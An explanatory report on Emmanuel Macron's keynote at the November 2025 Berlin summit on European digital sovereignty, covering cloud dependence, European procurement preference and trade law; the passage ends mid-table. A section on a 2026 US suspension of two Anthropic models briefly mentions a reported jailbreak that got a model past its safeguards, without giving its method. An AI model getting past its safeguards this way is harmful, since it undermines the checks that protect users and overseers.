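# Macron's keynote and the French positions at the Berlin summit on European digital sovereignty

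## What was the Berlin summit, and why was Macron there?

The Summit on European Digital Sovereignty was a one-day conference that the French and German governments held in Berlin on 18 November 2025. It covered Europe's reliance on American and Chinese technology and what governments might do to reduce it. French President Emmanuel Macron and German Chancellor Friedrich Merz gave the two keynote speeches and then held a joint press conference. Macron urged Europeans to favour European suppliers and to innovate before they regulate.

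Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state, company or person to choose, run and control digital technology without undue reliance on outsiders. Much of the worry about it in Europe concerns the cloud, meaning computing power, storage and software that customers rent over the internet from a provider's data centres. A city that keeps its tax records in the cloud depends on the provider to keep the service running, and on whatever laws the provider has to obey. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate this market, Hallam and Jones (2025) noted in *Germany news* on the day of the summit. Governments are large customers themselves, so the debate often includes public procurement, the buying of goods and services by public bodies. Legal rules on fair competition limit how far a ministry can simply pick the European bidder.

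### From the Sorbonne to Toulon

By the time of the Berlin summit, Macron had been arguing for European sovereignty for eight years. In a speech at the Sorbonne university in Paris in September 2017, a few months into his presidency, he proposed a more united, more sovereign and more democratic Europe. He returned in April 2024 to take stock. In that speech, *Europe—It Can Die*, Macron (2024) said that sovereignty had perhaps seemed a very French concept in 2017 but had gradually become a European one. As evidence he cited the EU's joint borrowing during the pandemic, its common purchase of vaccines, its break with Russian fuel and a battery programme that France and Germany had started in 2018. He warned that Europe could die because Europeans had handed their energy supply to Russia, their security (France excepted) to the United States, and other critical matters to China. He also counted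 the EU's digital laws among the successes, because they let Europe regulate both online content and the market. In Berlin, a year and a half later, he had the same goal but put innovation ahead of regulation.

The summit came out of the 25th Franco-German Council of Ministers, a joint meeting of the two cabinets in the French port of Toulon on 29 August 2025. Merz told reporters there that the Franco-German engine had "started up again", according to the German Federal Government's *Together for freedom, security and prosperity* (2025). Macron's government was close to collapse, and Euractiv reported, in an article on the website of the French foreign-policy institute Ifri, that he hoped Berlin's support would bolster his standing in the EU.

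President Donald Trump had also put pressure on Europe earlier that week by threatening tariffs, or limits on exports of American chips and technology, against jurisdictions that regulate or tax digital services. Merz answered in Toulon that Europeans would not accept threats. According to the news service Agence Europe's *Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz reject any foreign interference*, Macron said any such sanctions would be tantamount to coercion and would require a European response. He added, in a point he would develop in Berlin, that sovereignty requires companies and industrial products as well as making one's own rules, and that in cloud technology "we are dependent".

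The two cabinets adopted an economic agenda with eight areas of work, including energy, labour markets and digital sovereignty. The Irish Times' *Merz and Macron anxious to speak the same political language* (2025) reported that it included 20 joint flagship projects. On digital sovereignty, the governments promised to help evaluate and update the EU's competition rules for large digital platforms, and to send the European Commission a joint proposal for simpler laws on AI, cybersecurity and data. They also set the date for the Berlin summit.

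Macron praised a convergence with Germany on "European preference", the principle that buyers, public ones first, should favour European suppliers. His descriptions of Franco-German agreement need some checking against the documents. He also announced that the two countries had settled their differences on nuclear power, but Agence Europe found the wording of the joint text more nuanced than his account. In a July 2026 declaration (German Chancellery, 2026), the two governments welcomed "significant progress" on the Toulon agenda, though they were assessing their own work.

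### The day in Berlin

On 17 November, the day before the summit, Macron hosted Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, in Paris. They signed a letter of intent for Ukraine to buy up to 100 Rafale fighter jets, along with drones and air defence systems, over ten years (Reynier, *Ukraine signs deal with France for 100 Rafale jets*, 2025). The letter is not a binding contract (Chatham House, *Ukraine’s arms deal with France faces major hurdles*, 2025).

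The summit took place at the Gasometer, a converted gas holder on Berlin's EUREF campus. According to the programme, *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), three people were to open it at ten in the morning. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's minister for digital transformation and government modernisation, was the host. Roland Lescure was France's minister of economics, finance and "industrial and digital sovereignty". Henna Virkkunen, executive vice-president for "tech sovereignty, security and democracy", represented the European Commission, the EU's executive, which drafts EU laws and enforces many of them. Two of the three had "sovereignty" in their job titles, which gives some idea of how widely the term had spread since 2017.

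Two more French ministers attended: Anne Le Hénanff, minister of state for AI and digital affairs, who was to give a midday press conference with Wildberger, and David Amiel, minister of state for the civil service and state reform. *Summit for More Digital Sovereignty Starts in Berlin* (2025), the announcement from the German digital ministry (BMDS), includes statements from both of them and from Wildberger. The three statements differ in emphasis. Wildberger asked for ambitious reform of Europe's digital and AI laws and far less bureaucracy. Le Hénanff also wanted simplification, but "targeted" and alongside demanding positions on data protection. Amiel wanted a European preference in procurement, a phrase Wildberger did not use.

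France and Germany reported that more than 900 people attended the summit in a note to the other member states on 2 December, the Council of the EU's *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty* (2025). This is a better attendance figure than "over 1,000", which was a BMDS forecast. The German Chancellery's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe* (2025) repeated that forecast after the event without giving a count. BMDS had also announced digital ministers from 23 EU countries. According to the note, nearly all member states sent high-level delegations, though not always led by a minister.

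Companies played a large part in the summit. Exhibitors showed existing European products in six glass pavilions outside the hall. The French AI company Mistral AI shared one pavilion with the German software group SAP. In another, the quantum computing firms Pasqal and Quandela exhibited alongside the defence company Helsing. A third was for Wero, a European payment system. Firms also pledged at the summit to invest more than €12 billion in digital technology in Europe.

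Macron flew in during the afternoon, heise online's *Sovereignty Summit* reported. The ministry's event page, BMDS's *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty*, links to the text of Wildberger's opening speech but to no text of Macron's, so this account of Macron's words relies on agency and press reports, which agree on the main points. Merz told the audience that Europe could not leave the field to the United States and China, and should seek sovereignty at least where this was "possible and achievable". He doubted that politicians could create it through regulation or subsidies. Macron spoke of a "refusal to be a vassal" and proposed a European preference as the way to build European technology champions.

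At the evening press conference, Merz described the state as an "anchor customer", meaning that its steady orders give European suppliers a secure market. He also said he did not want to exclude anyone who follows the rules. Heise online judged that Macron went further, at least in words, because he saw choosing a European product where one exists as partly a matter of loyalty. The two had no common position on a digital services tax, which Merz's government was still discussing.

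Alongside the speeches, France and Germany announced seven areas for joint action. Digital Watch's *Europe ramps up bid for digital independence* lists simpler EU digital rules, competition in strategic markets, stronger protection for the most sensitive data, digital commons (shared resources such as open-source software), the EU's planned digital identity wallet, open-source tools for public administrations, and the most capable, or "frontier", AI models. It also reports plans for a Franco-German task force to work out what counts as a European digital service.

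In the evening Macron and Merz had dinner with Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister. The day before, Kyiv Post's *British PM Starmer to Join Macron and Merz in Berlin*, citing the agency AFP, reported that Starmer was not expected at the summit itself. The three discussed Ukraine, European security, Iran and Gaza, according to the article *Europe’s new diplomacy*, and agreed to confer more often. The dinner was part of the diplomacy over Ukraine that had also brought Zelensky to Paris, and there is little sign that it had anything to do with technology.

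### The laws in the background

The talk of simpler rules at the summit came a day before the Commission proposed its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law, on 19 November. At the press conference, both leaders backed changes they expected the package to include.

The oldest is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It requires organisations to have a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, to collect or use someone's personal information. It also gives people the right to see, correct and in many cases delete that information.

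The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law for a handful of very large platforms that the Commission designates as "gatekeepers". They have special duties, such as not ranking their own services above those of rivals. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers what appears on platforms. Platforms must deal with illegal content when someone reports it and explain why they remove posts. The largest must also assess and reduce wider risks to society, such as harm to elections or children.

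The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a few uses, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as software that screens job applicants, and places light requirements or none on most others. It has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots.

These laws govern how companies behave in the European market, wherever the companies come from, but none of them requires anyone to buy European. So Macron could say in Toulon that regulation left something out, and a European preference would need changes elsewhere, especially in procurement law.

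### The Declaration

The summit's most widely backed text, the *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), was an Austrian initiative, not a Franco-German one. It carries the date of the summit. Ministers had first discussed the idea at an EU Council meeting in June, according to MLex's *Digital sovereignty declaration signed by all EU member states* (2025). Austria then invited Virkkunen and representatives of all the member states to a working meeting in Vienna on 12 September. All the member states adopted the text shortly before the summit, according to Austria's note to its partners, the Council of the EU's *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025). Alexander Pröll, the Austrian state secretary for digitalisation, announced this from the stage in Berlin. The digital ministers of all 27 countries had signed, according to a June 2026 speech in the upper house of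 the Austrian Parliament (2026).

The signatories define digital sovereignty at two levels. For states, it is the ability to regulate their digital infrastructure, data and technologies. For individuals, businesses and institutions, it is the ability to act independently in the digital world and to make their own decisions about digital systems "without undue reliance on external actors". How much reliance this allows depends on "undue", which the signatories do not define. Austria's government was blunter in a cabinet paper six days before the summit. The Austrian Federal Chancellery's *Maßnahmen zur Stärkung der digitalen Souveränität der österreichischen Verwaltung* (2025) included in digital sovereignty the ability to resist the will of other actors, wording that does not appear in the text that 27 countries signed.

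The *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* states twice that sovereignty does not mean protectionism, and it calls self-sufficiency "neither realistic nor desirable". The signatories want Europe to stay open to partners who share its values. They also ask for effective protection of the most sensitive data against outside interference and against "extra European laws", presumably extraterritorial laws, which a state applies beyond its borders, for example to data that its companies hold abroad. But the text does not name the United States, China or any other foreign country. In *At the Sovereignty Summit, Europe Put Start-Ups on Stage*, Blankertz (2025) describes the declaration as catering both to people who want to promote the European economy and to people who want to avoid a real confrontation with Washington. That reading seems fair, and appealing to both groups is probably also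 how the declaration got 27 signatures.

Macron's most specific demand was on procurement, and the signatories moved only slightly toward it. They agreed that measures to unlock capital "can also include" a "targeted" use of public procurement to support demand for EU suppliers and their market share. This allows governments to adopt a European preference but does not require them to. The Declaration is in any case not legally binding, as its last paragraph states.

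In the same cabinet paper, the Austrian government proposed going further at home by making digital sovereignty a compulsory criterion in Austrian procurement law. It also planned to examine a rule that would let public bodies choose a non-European product only if no European one of equal quality was available. The ministers noted that international agreements would have to be taken into account.

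## What did Macron argue about Europe's technological dependence?

Macron gave the last keynote of the day. BMDS's *Programme* (2025) lists him for 15 minutes from 4 p.m., directly after Merz. News agencies quoted the speech in fragments, so the order of his points is unclear. He said that Europe should design its own technology, that neither its economy nor its democracy could depend on a few American companies, that public buyers should prefer European suppliers, and that the EU should innovate before regulating.

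Reports quote Macron's speech in slightly different words. AFP's *Macron urges Europe to cut reliance on US, Chinese tech giants* (2025) quotes him as saying that Europe "doesn't want to be the client of the big entrepreneurs", while Hallam and Jones have "major entrepreneurs" and other small changes. The subtitles of a BMDS highlight film match AFP's wording of this line, so they are probably Macron's own English and are the version to quote where reports conflict. Hallam and Jones also wrote that Macron wanted more of a "move fast and break things" attitude. That phrase has become associated with the speech, but it was their paraphrase, and they mistakenly credited Facebook's slogan to Google.

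Macron called his position "a refusal of being a vassal". A feudal vassal owed service to a lord in return for land, so the word implies obedience as well as commerce. Macron had also used it in April 2023, when he said that being an ally of the United States did not mean being its vassal. A senior official in his office was milder, saying that the summit was not about "confrontation" with the United States or even China, according to AFP's *Merz, Macron vow to fight for European digital 'sovereignty'* (2025).

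Unlike a customer who dislikes a supplier, a vassal can't go elsewhere. To justify the word, Macron had to show not only that Europeans buy a lot of foreign technology, but also that they would struggle to stop and that somebody could use this against them. His remarks that day contain four arguments, about the economy, democracy, continuity of service and regulation.

### The economy and the "Magnificent Seven"

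AFP quoted Macron as saying, "You cannot dedicate the strength of your economy to the 'Magnificent Seven'." "Dedicate" may be a slip for "delegate", the verb in his next sentence. The Magnificent Seven is a stock market nickname for Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla.

The argument holds only if AI, cloud services, semiconductors and quantum computing matter a great deal for future growth, the companies that own them keep much of the gain, and Europe can build its own. Macron was optimistic that Europe can, pointing to its talent, growing computing capacity and single market of 450 million people, according to TRT World's *Germany, France push EU to secure digital sovereignty* (2025). He put some of the blame on buyers, who in his view had "a fascination with non-European solutions".

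In July 2025 the analysts Synergy Research Group estimated that three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, together held about 70% of the European cloud market. All European providers combined held about 15%, down from 29% in 2017.

The European Commission puts spending on foreign digital products at €264 billion a year. The figure appears to come from a 2025 estimate by the French consultancy Asterès for Cigref, an association of large French organisations that buy digital technology. Asterès estimated what European organisations pay American companies for cloud services and business software, so the figure excludes chips, phones and laptops, as well as anything from China. The €12 billion that companies pledged to invest at the Berlin summit equals a little over two weeks of this spending.

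AFP also cites a comparison by Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, which put data-centre capacity at 16 gigawatts in Europe in 2024, against 48 in the United States and 38 in China. These figures measure how much electrical power the machines located in each place can draw, regardless of who owns them. A new Microsoft data centre in Frankfurt would presumably raise the European total without reducing Europe's technological dependence.

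None of these numbers shows that Europe loses by the arrangement, because the buyers got software and computing for the €264 billion they spent. A machine-tool maker in Stuttgart that rents servers from Amazon can put its own engineers to work on machine tools. This is the usual argument for trade, and SAP chief executive Christian Klein came close to it at the summit when he said that Europe should apply AI in the industries it is already good at.

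Macron partly agreed. TRT World quoted him as saying, "Adoption is the new race." This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case. If the race is to adopt AI quickly, a company should take the best tool available today, which will often be American, and pressure to wait for a European one would slow it down. He seems to have wanted both fast adoption and European tools, but in the reported passages he doesn't say which should take priority.

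Market power is the better defence of the economic argument. When three suppliers hold most of a market and switching is expensive, they can raise prices and take more of the gains from trade. The Commission takes this risk seriously, and the EU's digital chief announced at the summit that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services could face stricter competition rules. Still, more competition is a remedy for market power, and where the competitor is based matters less.

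Merz said that digital sovereignty has costs "but the costs of digital dependence are even higher". The economic argument depends on this claim, but AFP's report gives no figures for either cost. The claim may well be true for some services and false for others.

### Platforms, democracy and children

Macron drew applause when he said that Europeans could not delegate "the whole functioning of your democracy" to the same seven companies and called the idea "unbearable".

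The reasoning behind this is familiar from his earlier speeches and the wider European debate. Many people get their news and political arguments through a few platforms, whose ranking software determines what each person sees. The software's designers have a commercial reason to favour whatever holds attention, and European voters can't remove the people who run the companies.

Numeum, the trade body of the French digital industry, reported that "cognitive sovereignty" had entered the debate in Berlin. The term covers better protection of children from global platforms and control of the content that shapes opinion. Numeum did not attribute it to Macron, and the news agencies did not quote him on minors that day, but in June 2025 he had called for a ban on social media for children under 15.

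"Magnificent Seven" is a poor label for this problem. The group includes Alphabet, which owns YouTube, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, but also Nvidia, which makes chips, and Tesla, which makes cars. It leaves out X and TikTok, which have been central to European arguments about elections.

The harm to minors is an argument for regulation, which the EU already has in the DSA, more than for technological independence. A European platform funded by advertising would have the same reasons to hold its users' attention, so a 13-year-old who can't stop scrolling would be no better off using it. Age limits and design rules apply to every platform on the market, whoever owns it.

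Ownership of the platforms matters more when a government takes its companies' side, as Trump did in August 2025 when he threatened to punish jurisdictions that regulate digital services. That threat would have had no force if the platforms had been European. This narrower version of the democratic argument, that dependence makes European law harder to enforce, is the easiest to defend.

Numeum's phrase about controlling content also warrants some caution, because a government that can decide which content shapes opinion can use that power against its opponents, even without a foreign platform.

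### The Cloudflare outage

On the day of the summit, a failure at the American company Cloudflare took a large number of websites offline. Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up delivery and filtering out attacks. According to heise online's paraphrase, Macron said that European solutions are not available everywhere, and that the outage showed how important it was to agree at European level and put suitable security mechanisms in place. It is not clear whether he said this in the keynote or at the evening press conference.

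The outage is weak evidence of foreign dependence. *The struggle for digital sovereignty (II)*, an article on the website German Foreign Policy, notes that it paralysed services in the United States as well as in Europe. American companies went down too, although their supplier was American and subject to American law. Cloudflare traced the failure to its own mistake. A change to a database doubled the size of a file that its bot-detection software reads, and the software crashed. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

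The outage is good evidence that too many websites rely on one supplier. European suppliers also fail. In March 2021 a fire destroyed a data centre in Strasbourg belonging to OVHcloud, the largest French cloud company, and some customers permanently lost their data. Octave Klaba, OVHcloud's founder, was on the summit's panel about cloud sovereignty.

The usual protection against a supplier's failure is a second supplier and a tested way of switching to it. That supplier could be European, and a larger European industry would give buyers more choice. But if governments steered their orders to one national champion, they could end up just as vulnerable to the failure of a single supplier. Macron reportedly concluded that Europe needs security mechanisms for when a big supplier fails. The outage supports that conclusion, which is more modest than his talk of vassals.

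### Champions and rules

Macron argued that rules are of little use if Europe produces no technology of its own. TRT World quoted him as saying that if the Americans and the Chinese have all the champions, Europe may have the world's best regulations, "but we won't be regulating anything".

Taken literally, this claim is wrong, because the EU's digital laws also bind foreign companies. Most of the gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act are American, so Europe would still have plenty to regulate without technology companies of its own.

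A more defensible reading is that Europe needs its own champions to enforce its rules. A regulator's last resort is to keep a product off the market, and this threat only works if customers can manage without the product. If there is no alternative, a ban would hurt Europe's own hospitals and businesses, and both the supplier and its government know this.

Even so, the argument requires only alternatives good enough to switch to, which could be mid-sized companies, open-source software or suppliers from a third country such as Japan or Canada, rather than giant champions. It also doesn't follow that Europe should regulate less in the meantime, which is a separate claim about what holds European companies back.

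### The Claude Fable cut-off

A much better example than Cloudflare came seven months after the summit. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the American AI company Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Its other models stayed available.

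The order came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department's role. The US government decided that foreigners should lose access, and Anthropic complied by switching the models off for all customers worldwide, including Americans, although French coverage often described a cut-off "in Europe".

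The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting Fable 5 past its safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration and was unimpressed, because the technique found a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic's Mythos finds flaws in code so that defenders can fix them, and the wider worry was that attackers could use the same ability for cyberattacks. None of the stated reasons concerned Europe.

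The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 globally on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The week before, the government had let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions, a power some European lawmakers called a "kill switch".

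Macron first tried to get the models back. He hosted the G7 summit in Évian from 15 to 17 June, where the other members were "quite annoyed and upset" about the unequal treatment, Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026). Macron led talks there on a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models, and met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). He predicted progress within weeks, according to Reuters' *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026).

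He also criticised the American decision as "strictly nationalist", according to Brasil 247's *Macron articula alternativa ao bloqueio de Trump a modelos de IA* (2026), which relayed Bloomberg's reporting. He accepted the aim of keeping such models away from authoritarian regimes, but said countries could not respond by failing to cooperate.

Two days later, on 19 June (BTA, *France Politics*, 2026), Macron returned to the theme of the Berlin summit at an Élysée reception for the tenth anniversary of the technology fair VivaTech. He called for support for open-source software and a preference for European technology. Otherwise, he warned, Europeans would be consumers of technology made by others (Lellouche, *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source*, 2026).

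His ministers drew the same lesson. In RTL's *L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West* (2026), Le Hénanff argued that the suspension would help Europe reduce its technological dependencies. In parliament, Paul Midy, a member of Macron's party, asked what the French would say if their nuclear deterrent depended on a decision by Trump. He wanted an effort like de Gaulle's to build the bomb. According to the Assemblée nationale's official record, *Accès à Fable 5*, Lescure found the parallel relevant and said France had to use every means to build a sovereign French and European AI.

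The comparison with the bomb is too strong for what happened in June. Customers lost the best available model for less than three weeks and could use others in the meantime. The comparison would fit better if hospitals or armies came to rely on one model with no backup.

But the episode does show why a supplier's nationality matters, which the Cloudflare outage could not. A company that bought from both Anthropic and OpenAI would have had a backup if either one broke down. It would have had less protection from Washington, because OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners that same month, at the US government's request. Spreading orders among American suppliers protects a buyer from a fault at one of them, but not from a decision by the government that has authority over them all.

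### Substitutes, trade and chips

The main difficulty with Macron's case is that Europe had no equal substitute for the American models, which is why he sought access to them in Évian. Even Midy, who was arguing for independence, described Fable 5 as the most capable AI in the world. A European company that gave up such a model for a weaker one would accept worse work or higher costs every day to avoid an interruption that might last a few weeks. That could be sensible for a defence ministry, but probably not for a furniture retailer.

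Money is part of the difficulty. Lescure told parliament that France had to scale up, and cited an extra €650 million for the state investment plan France 2030. That is about 0.25% of the estimated €264 billion that Europeans spend each year on American cloud services and software. There are also political obstacles. Hallam and Jones mention critics who doubt that dozens of smaller countries can overcome their problems with regulation, cooperation, duplicated effort and raw materials while competing with two more cohesive giants.

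Replacing American software would not end Europe's dependence on foreign hardware. A French model in a French data centre would most likely still run on processors designed by Nvidia, one of Macron's seven, and manufactured in Taiwan. The US government controls exports of advanced chips as well as models. Europe also relies on China and other parts of Asia for hardware, including laptop components.

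Losing access to foreign chips would have a less abrupt effect, though. An installed processor keeps working when a government stops further sales, whereas a service rented over the internet can disappear overnight, as Fable 5 did. A chip embargo would stop Europe from adding computing capacity before it stopped Europe from using what it had. This is a fair reason to start with cloud services and models, even if the chips remain foreign.

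American and Asian chipmakers also depend on Europe, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. This suggests a more limited aim than making everything at home. Europe would need enough alternatives to get through an interruption, and would need to supply enough of what others need that they would hesitate to cause one. Clubic reported that Amodei urged the leaders in Évian to resist the temptation to fragment. His company has an obvious interest in open markets, but the limited aim is compatible with his advice.

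To pursue that aim, governments have to distinguish dangerous dependencies from those that are merely large. In June 2026, France and Germany planned to have experts from both countries develop a common framework for assessing Europe's critical digital dependencies, along with a joint catalogue of sovereign products, according to the announcement that accompanies BMDS's *Franco-German Joint paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026). The paper is dated 17 June, the day Macron was in Évian asking for access to American models.

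## What would a "European preference" mean, and who would count as European?

Macron's main remedy for dependence was to change what Europeans buy. "European preference needs to become our guiding principle, starting with public procurement," he said in Berlin, according to AFP. In a second AFP report, carried by Space Daily, he asks for European technology companies to be preferred in contracts generally, and especially in public ones. The agencies do not quote him on how strong the preference should be or which companies would qualify. Lescure, his economics minister, said at the summit that he wanted the principle in both procurement and regulation, but that it was not about a general exclusion of American providers, according to heise online's *European Digital Summit*.

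A lot of money depends on the details. Public procurement is around 15% of EU GDP, according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules*, or about €2.5 trillion a year, according to Népszava's *Brüsszeli fordulat* (2026). Digital technology is only part of that total, which also includes roads, medicines and school meals.

### "Chinese exclusivity" and "American preference"

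Macron justified a European preference by arguing that everyone else has one. He said the Chinese have "a Chinese exclusivity" and the Americans "a very strong American preference". He was roughly right about China. He was also right about the United States when it comes to steel and office furniture, but much less so for software and cloud services.

The main American rule is the Buy American Act of 1933, which requires federal agencies to favour domestic goods. A manufactured product generally counts as domestic if it is made in the United States and American parts account for at least 65% of its component costs, a share due to rise to 75% in 2029. Civilian agencies apply the preference by adding a penalty to the foreign price when they compare bids. The penalty is 20% if the best domestic bid comes from a large company and 30% if it comes from a small one. For example, if a foreign desk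 costs $100 and a large American company offers an equivalent for $115, the agency treats the foreign desk as if it cost $120 and buys the American one.

But the US government waives the Act, for contracts above certain values, for countries that have signed procurement agreements with it, including every EU member. Congress has also exempted commercial information technology since 2004, so an agency can buy a foreign laptop or software package without the penalty. And the Act applies to goods and construction materials, not to cloud computing, which is a service. A European cloud company selling to the US government therefore doesn't face the 20% penalty, though it does face entrenched American competitors and expensive security approvals. The US government does ban some suppliers by name on security grounds, including the Chinese company Huawei and the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky.

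China's procurement law, in force since 2003, requires public bodies to buy domestic goods and services unless these cannot be obtained in China on reasonable terms. In September 2025, seven weeks before Macron spoke, the Chinese government announced a 20% price advantage for goods made in China, starting in January 2026. Foreign companies with factories in China can also benefit. These rules also amount to a preference with exceptions, but in computing, China's practice is closer to the term Macron used. In December 2023, Chinese authorities published lists of approved processors and operating systems for government computers, and every product on them was Chinese.

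So Macron's comparison supports a rule against Chinese bidders better than one against American cloud companies. It also doesn't show that a preference is a good idea, because if buying American makes desks more expensive, American taxpayers pay the difference.

### Ways to favour a supplier

The mildest way for a government to favour European suppliers is to give them a bonus when scoring bids. The bonus can be a price adjustment, like the American one, or extra points for quality, for example when a supplier can show that no foreign government could interrupt the service. This limits how much extra the buyer pays for a European supplier, because a European bid that is too expensive still loses.

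EU law already contains a small bonus of this kind. Under the 2014 rules for utilities such as water and energy companies, a utility choosing between equivalent bids for supplies must prefer the one whose products come mainly from the EU or from countries with a procurement agreement. Prices count as equal if they differ by no more than 3%. The utility can also reject a bid if more than half of its value comes from countries without an agreement.

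Another method is to require a minimum share of European content. The Commission proposed this in March 2026 for public purchases of certain steel, concrete, aluminium and electric vehicles, according to Mondaq's *The EU Industrial Accelerator Act*. Euractiv's *Douze pays s'opposent à la volonté française d'une préférence européenne* explains that two EU defence programmes, SAFE and EDIP, require at least two-thirds European components. The share is harder to calculate for a cloud service than for a car, whose content customs officers have long experience of counting. If engineers in Lyon run a cloud service on Taiwanese processors with open-source code from volunteers on four continents, it isn't obvious what percentage of the service is European.

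The harshest method is to reserve a contract so that only European companies may bid. A contract's buyer can also exclude a particular company on security grounds, but the buyer must identify a risk, such as espionage or a foreign government's power to stop the service, and would have to exclude a European company that posed the same risk.

### What trade law allows

EU procurement directives require public buyers to treat bidders equally, including companies from countries that have joined the Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA), an optional World Trade Organization treaty. Its members include the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada, but not China.

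Each party to the GPA lists the public bodies, goods and services that it opens to the others' suppliers, and the contract value above which the rules apply. For a ministry buying services, the threshold is roughly €140,000. For the contracts covered, a party may not treat the others' suppliers worse than its own. It may not treat a locally established company less favourably because it is foreign-owned, and it generally may not demand domestic content. There are exceptions for purchases indispensable to national security and for measures necessary to protect public order or safety.

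A French ministry that rejected Microsoft's Irish subsidiary only because its parent company is American would therefore risk a breach on any contract that the lists cover. Whether they cover a given cloud contract is debatable, because the EU opened computer services only to suppliers from countries that opened the same service in return, and the lists' categories predate cloud computing.

Companies from countries outside the GPA have a much weaker position. In the *Kolin* case, in October 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a Turkish construction company could not claim equal treatment in a Croatian railway tender, because Turkey had no agreement with the EU that guaranteed it. In *Qingdao*, in March 2025, the court applied the same reasoning to a Chinese trainmaker in Romania, but it also held that only the EU can make general rules about such companies' access. A railway can reject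 a Chinese bid in a particular tender, but the Romanian parliament cannot pass a law excluding all Chinese bids. The same limit applies to France, so Macron needed the EU to turn his preference into law.

### The Public Procurement Act

Macron's speech in Berlin added pressure for a reform that the European Commission had already promised. In her political guidelines for 2024 to 2029, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised to enable a preference for European products in certain strategic sectors, and in her 2025 State of the Union address she promised a "made in Europe" criterion (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). By July 2026 lawyers were analysing an internal Commission draft, and Clifford Chance's *EU public procurement reform* (2026) called it the most ambitious overhaul of EU public procurement since 2014.

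On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the three directives of 2014 with a single regulation that would include nearly all the methods above. According to Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation*, public buyers could restrict a tender to EU and "covered" bidders, require a minimum share of EU or covered content, or give EU and covered bids an advantage in price or points. "Covered" means that the supplier or product benefits from one of the EU's procurement commitments, such as the GPA or a free trade agreement. The Commission could close particular purchases to bidders that are not covered if the EU's strategic interests required it. It could also reduce a country's coverage if that country did not give Europeans reciprocal access.

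Two less obvious changes might help European technology companies as much as an explicit preference. Buyers would normally have to give quality at least 30% of the total score, so a cheaper American or Chinese bid would be less likely to win on price alone. They would also have to consider security interests throughout a purchase, including "harmful strategic dependencies", a phrase similar to the language in Macron's speech.

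The word "covered" is a problem for Macron's purposes, though, because an American company whose service falls within the GPA would be treated like a French one. A Chinese company would not, and Euronews' *European Commission proposes an EU preference in public contracts* (2026) described the proposal as excluding Chinese firms. Népszava likewise wrote that Chinese companies would lose out mainly where there is no reciprocal market opening. In Berlin, Macron had directed his sharpest remarks at seven American companies. A preference designed this way would leave them largely unaffected, unless the Commission cut back American coverage or decided that it had never included cloud services.

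The proposal also contains no general duty to buy European. Kroet and Pandiello (2026) reported in *EU's procurement overhaul sets framework for 'European preference'* that it provides common rules for preferences that other, sector-specific laws would require. For cloud and AI, the relevant law is the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which the Commission proposed on 3 June. It includes a preference margin in public procurement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Public procurement preference margin* (2026), and graded levels of sovereignty for cloud services.

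The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both approve the procurement regulation. Loyens & Loeff expects a close contest over how far the preference should go. Under the Commission's timetable, the rules would not apply until two years after the law enters into force. Even if Parliament and the Council took a year to agree, no ministry could use the rules before autumn 2029, more than two years after Macron leaves office.

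### The task force's definition

All of these rules need a way to tell a European supplier from a foreign one, and France and Germany gave this job to the task force they created in Berlin. According to Digital Watch, it was to define a European digital service, develop indicators of sovereignty and work on policy tools for sectors such as cloud and AI. Its members came from the German digital ministry, the German Chancellery and the French economics ministry's business department, the Direction générale des Entreprises (BMDS, *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität*, 2026). On 9 June 2026, Newman described the definition as still forthcoming and reported that the French government hoped it would shape future EU rules (*France, Germany set to unveil joint ‘European digital service’ criteria*, 2026).

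The Franco-German Joint Paper that BMDS published on 17 June contains no such definition. It defines digital sovereignty as "the capability and capacity to develop, provide, use, adapt and control digital technologies" in an independent, self-determined and secure way, so that the EU, a state, an administration or a private organisation has the final say over its own processes.

This goes further than the declaration that 27 countries signed in November, which required the ability to decide "without undue reliance" on outsiders. A country with no technology industry could meet the November standard by switching between several foreign suppliers, but Europe needs an industry of its own to "develop" and "provide" technology. Macron took this view in Berlin, and the French seem to have got what they wanted on this point.

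The two governments then break sovereignty down into six dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
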